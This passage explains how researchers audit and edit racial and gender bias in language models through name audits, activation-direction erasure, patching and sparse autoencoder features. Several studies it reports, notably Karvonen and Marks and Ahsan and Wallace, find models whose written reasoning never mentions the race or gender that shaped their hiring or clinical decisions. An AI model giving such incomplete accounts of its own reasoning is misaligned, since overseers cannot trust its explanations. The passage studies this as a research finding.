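Image researchers addressed the problem of bundled cues early. Studies of gender recognition had compared error rates on photographs of different people, but photographs of people with different skin tones may also differ in hairstyle, age or lighting. One earlier study had digitally changed the skin colour in real photographs, but found that changing hair length would take too much work. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan and colleagues instead generated artificial faces in which they could vary skin tone, hair length and age separately. Their experiment pointed to bias related to hair length and age, among other features, whereas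 a conventional comparison of photographs had suggested a bias related to skin colour. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to systems that identify people, and used human judgements to check the artificial faces.

For names, the equivalent is to vary race and status independently. Suppose that a model gives job applicants these average scores (the figures are invented):

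| | Name suggests higher status | Name suggests lower status |
|---|---|---|
| White-coded name | 80 | 74 |
| Black-coded name | 79 | 73 |

An audit that compared higher-status White names with lower-status Black names would find a 7-point gap and might attribute all of it to race. The full table shows that race accounts for 1 point and status for 6. It also shows whether status matters more for one racial group than the other.

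Suitable names are hard to find. In Morla and colleagues' survey, nobody read any White-coded name as lower in status, so their list could not fill the top right cell. An auditor can signal status in other ways. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of peer review, varies both the author's name and the prestige of the author's university. But that kind of information may be relevant to the task. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions being a vice president at a consulting firm, which signals high status but also gives the model useful information about the kind of advice the user needs.

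The auditor should also use several names for each group and more than one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting results for each cue separately, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions. They also advise checking what race the model infers from each cue and what else the cue changes, such as the length or difficulty of the text.

The race a model infers may depend on the applicant's wealth. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that the standard method of guessing American voters' race, which uses surnames and addresses, was more likely to classify Black voters as White if they lived in richer neighbourhoods. In three southern states, using Gemini 3.0 Flash instead weakened this pattern by roughly half. If a model in an audit makes similar errors, a Black-coded name will be a weaker signal of race on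 an application from a wealthy area. An effect of race could then look smaller for wealthy applicants only because the model recognised fewer of them as Black.

Abeliuk and colleagues doubt that auditors should always try to separate race from class. Real names signal both, so testing artificial combinations may reveal little about how a model treats its actual users. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to isolating sex from its social meaning also applies here, since lower status may be part of what it means to be Black in a given society. An auditor who wants to know whether people called Jamal get worse advice can use ordinary names without separating the two signals. Separating them is more useful to a developer who has found a difference and needs to know what to change.

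## Editing a language model's representation of race and gender

A name carries several signals at once, so swapping names in the text cannot always show which signal a model responds to. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the model's internal representation of race or gender while keeping the text the same. This requires full access to the model, so they mostly use models that anyone can download.

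### Concepts as directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers, called activations, make up the model's internal state.

A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction, a combination of activations that rises or falls with the concept. A single activation rarely represents a concept on its own. The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as texts about men and about women, and subtract the average activations for one set from the average for the other. To measure how strongly a new text expresses the concept, a researcher scales the direction to length 1, multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching number in the direction, and adds the products.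 This sum is the text's projection onto the direction.

The direction captures every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the texts about men mention football more often, the direction will partly represent football.

### A gap that appears with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen 111 real résumés from IT workers and decide whether to interview each candidate. They varied the name and pronouns on each résumé to signal a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another was a warning against discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups.

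With these short prompts, the average racial gap in interview rates was at most 2 percentage points in all seven models. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding the employer's name (Meta), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, all seven models favoured Black candidates, by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and by almost 12 points for Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model. The models also tended to favour women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

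Asking GPT-4o, Gemini and an older Claude model to write brief reasoning first reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. When the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points.

Meta's careers page includes passages praising diverse backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour minorities. But the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

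A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed, and again found no mention. In one case, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams despite its poor format, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker partly because of the format. Some of the 63 decisions probably changed by chance, but Claude's interview rates in this test were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates, so chance cannot explain them all.

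### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks next edited the four openly available models while they were running. They learned a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of invented decision scenarios, in which names signalled the person's group. For race, the calculation at each layer is:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + 0.0001)

u = d / ‖d‖

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

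Here r₁ and r₂ are the average activations for White-coded and Black-coded names. The first line subtracts them and divides each number by its usual spread, σ, so that a few highly variable activations do not dominate. The second line scales the result to length 1. The third finds b, the midpoint between the two groups' projections. The last line moves the projection of any activation list v to that midpoint. The gender edit works the same way, and the researchers apply both edits to every token at every layer.

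Suppose an internal state has only two numbers, each with a spread of 1, and the averages are (5, 2) for White-coded names and (1, 2) for Black-coded names. Then u is (1, 0) and b is 3. The edit changes (1.5, 4) to (3, 4). It sets the first number to 3 for every candidate, so it can be applied without knowing anyone's race.

A simpler edit would set the projection to zero, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In this example, it lies outside the range between the two groups. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on models from Google's Gemma-3 family, the edit damaged the models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

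The midpoint edit almost eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test. The table shows interview rates averaged over the four anti-bias instructions and the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before editing: White, Black | After editing: White, Black | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9%, 45.5% | 33.2%, 32.7% | −0.10 |
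| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3%, 58.6% | 66.9%, 67.1% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2%, 85.1% | 86.5%, 86.9% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5%, 80.7% | 79.5%, 79.1% | −0.48 |

The edit worked equally well when the employer was General Motors and the prompt asked for only the best candidates. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and never more than 2.5. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With a single instruction, an edited model could still have a gender gap of 5.4 points.

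Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias. This fits Mistral, where the Black candidates' rate fell to the White candidates' level, but not Gemma-3 12B, where the edit had the side effect of greatly raising interview rates for everyone. A general shift like this can narrow a gap by itself, because a name affects the decision only when the candidate is near the borderline.

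### The college test

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination, but other details can still suggest a person's race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding membership in a college's alumni technology network to résumés without names. The colleges were Howard and Georgetown in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students.

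All four models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit again removed most of the gap.

| Model | Advantage for Howard and Morehouse before editing (points) | After editing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may signal prestige, region and academic focus as well as race. Pairing colleges from the same city makes region an unlikely explanation, and they tried to choose colleges of similar academic standing, but they could not match the colleges on everything. Morehouse, for example, admits only men.

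Karvonen and Marks therefore rely on the editing result, which they call their strongest evidence that race was responsible. They derived the race direction from a different dataset, in which names signalled race, rather than fitting it to these résumés. Removing it still closed the gap between colleges, so the models were probably responding to the race that the colleges suggested.

### Could the direction carry status as well?

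The weakness in this argument is that a direction learned from names may contain status as well as race, in which case removing it would also remove the confounder.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows a similar problem with classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal state. The paper tested such a classifier on internal states that did not contain the concept. The classifier correctly performed at chance when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but its accuracy rose above chance when the two were correlated, because it could use information about the task instead.

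Suppose a model's internal state consists of one number for race and one for status, and its decisions depend only on status. White-coded names average (1, 1) and Black-coded names average (−1, −1). The direction learned from these names is (0.71, 0.71), which weights race and status equally, and the midpoint between the two averages is (0, 0).

If the two pairs of colleges have the same averages as the names, the edit moves both to (0, 0) and the gap disappears, even though race never affected a decision. If the colleges differ only in status, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the edit moves them to (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The difference in status falls from 2 to 1, so the gap is halved. In general, the share of a pure status gap that the edit removes is

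(u · s)²

where s is a status direction of length 1. In the example, this is 0.71², or one half. If the names had differed by 2 in race and only 0.5 in status, it would be about 6%.

The edit removed almost the whole gap in some models, which suggests that the colleges and names share much of the same signal. This result does not show which part of that signal the models used. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the real edit applies a different direction at every layer and partial removals could add up. The published formula also removes race and gender together.

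Other experiments could separate the possibilities. A researcher could learn a status direction from people of the same race, for example by comparing White-coded names that suggest different social classes. Subtracting the status component from the race direction would then leave

u − (u · s) s

which the researcher would scale back to length 1. Erasing a random direction would help to check whether any disturbance of this size closes the gap. If the linear picture is roughly right, the results should be as follows.

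| Direction erased | Gap if the model responds only to race | Gap if the model responds only to status |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction from names | Closes | Closes |
| Status | Remains | Closes |
| Race without its status component | Closes | Remains |
| Random | Remains | Remains |

Karvonen and Marks report neither a status control nor a random control, and no published study seems to have applied either to this gap. Mistral would be a good model for the test because its racial gap is large and the original edit barely changed its interview rate for White candidates.

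In the nearest published experiment, Fuentes and Mueller (2026, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*) learned an "expertise" direction from sentences in which people describe themselves as experts or novices. They tested it on a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task with three smaller models. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations towards expertise raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. So the direction, or something correlated with it, can affect hiring decisions.

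In a separate test with questions about work, the same direction also responded to users' stated race, gender and income. But in the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant racial or gender differences in hiring rates, and they did not try erasing the direction.

### Other reasons to suspect race

Evidence from outside the editing experiment makes status a less likely explanation. If the models favoured prestige, they should have favoured candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which usually rank higher among American colleges. Status could explain the actual gap only if the models preferred candidates who seemed less privileged.

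In the study of Chilean surnames described earlier, Abdullah X found little sign of a preference in either direction, even in a model that inferred status from every elite surname when it could have declined to guess. This evidence is only indirect because the models, names and country were all different.

In a larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidate profiles that omitted names but stated race, gender, disability status and qualifications. Models further trained to follow instructions and human norms selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and women 13% more often than men. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. The models' preference can therefore arise without names that suggest social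 class, and it does not simply copy employers' behaviour.

The same models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. This is evidence against a general tendency to favor disadvantaged people, although lower estimates of a disabled candidate's ability to do a particular job might mask such a tendency.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the preference to further training. They compared ten models with earlier versions that had learned only to predict text, and found that the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large in the further-trained models. Part of the increase may come from the models learning to do the task at all, because the earlier versions barely responded to qualifications either. In one model, Olmo-3-32B, further training changed the contribution of race and gender very little in the early layers and much more in the deeper ones.

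The combined evidence makes race a better explanation than status for the gap between names. The editing experiment adds less to that conclusion than Karvonen and Marks suggest, though it shows that the names and the colleges affect the models similarly.

### Copying gender and race between texts

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. If copying activations from a sentence about a man makes the model describe a man, those activations carry information that the model can use. This is stronger evidence than showing only that the activations encode the information.

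In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where a model stores patients' gender and race. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. It described 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis as women, while the real figure is about 76%.

They took activations from the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied them into the request for a patient description, one layer and one token at a time. To measure the effect of each copy, they calculated

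(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p* are the probabilities that the model writes "Male" before and after the change. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.5, meaning that the change closed half of the distance to certainty.

The model represented gender mainly at layer 18, in the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activations there at normal strength did not change the patient's gender, but doubling them made every patient male. Activations from "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer also made patients male. In 25 of 26 cases, they changed the pronouns in unrelated sentences about nurses and secretaries.

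Race was harder to change than gender. Ahsan and colleagues tried to change the race the model gave to patients with hepatitis B, whom it usually described as Asian, and patients with sarcoidosis, whom it usually described as Black. Layer 4 and layers 18 to 20 all affected race, but changing a single layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender. Changing 11 neighbouring layers together worked better, so the researchers concluded that the model's representation of race is more spread out than its representation of gender.

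They also used patching to study a medical judgement. They removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, inserted male or female activations, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The inserted gender influenced its answers. Both versions use the same words, so the test avoids the problem of choosing a suitable name. But the inserted activations may still carry information besides gender. Those from "prostate", for instance, probably also reflect age and illness.

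### A feature for Black patients that responds to cocaine

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then strengthen the feature or switch it off.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features that predict whether a hospital patient is Black or White. Only 4.3% of the patients' discharge summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in Gemma-2-2B, and its counterpart in the larger Gemma-2-9B had 0.72.

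These features responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace regard the last three as stigmatising associations the model has learned. The features also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy.

To test whether the features affected decisions, the researchers strengthened them while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning.

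Ahsan and Wallace interpret the increase as an effect of race, since the models usually described the altered patients as Black. But a feature that also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds may represent violence directly, so strengthening it could make a patient seem dangerous even if race alone had no effect. Stating the patient's race in otherwise identical summaries and asking the same question would help test for an effect of race itself. Strengthening a separate feature for violence would show how much of the increase the idea of violence could produce by itself.

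Switching the feature off reduced stereotypes when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition and model | No change | Anti-stereotype instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

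The method worked less well on more realistic tasks, such as using a patient's notes to judge whether they were at risk of one of these conditions. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that such features are more promising for detecting reliance on race than for removing it.

### Race mixed with geography and language

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined what else representations of race contain. They studied three models, using toxic statements about minorities and sentences from clinical notes. They trained a classifier to predict race from each model's activations. Then they looked for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights, and listed the words that each neuron made more likely.

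Some neurons promoted names of racial groups, while others promoted countries, languages, Chinese surnames or words about colonialism. The mixture also depended on the data. For notes that suggested race only indirectly, through a patient's language or country of origin, the direction for White patients pointed mainly to Russia and Eastern Europe, so erasing it would largely erase a direction for Russia. Hu and colleagues explain that Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in these notes.

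They also asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For misclassified patients, the researchers then reversed the effect of neurons linked to the wrong answer. Reversing the neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected all the errors tested in Qwen2.5-7B, 75% in Mistral-7B and about 80% in Llama. Neurons linked to indirect cues had a weaker effect.

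These figures probably overstate how well the method isolates race. The models had only three racial categories to choose from, so suppressing the wrong answer left two, one of which was correct. Stronger edits also made the models less stable, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers fitted none of the categories. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen neurons and testing patients whom the models had classified correctly would help show how specific the effect is.
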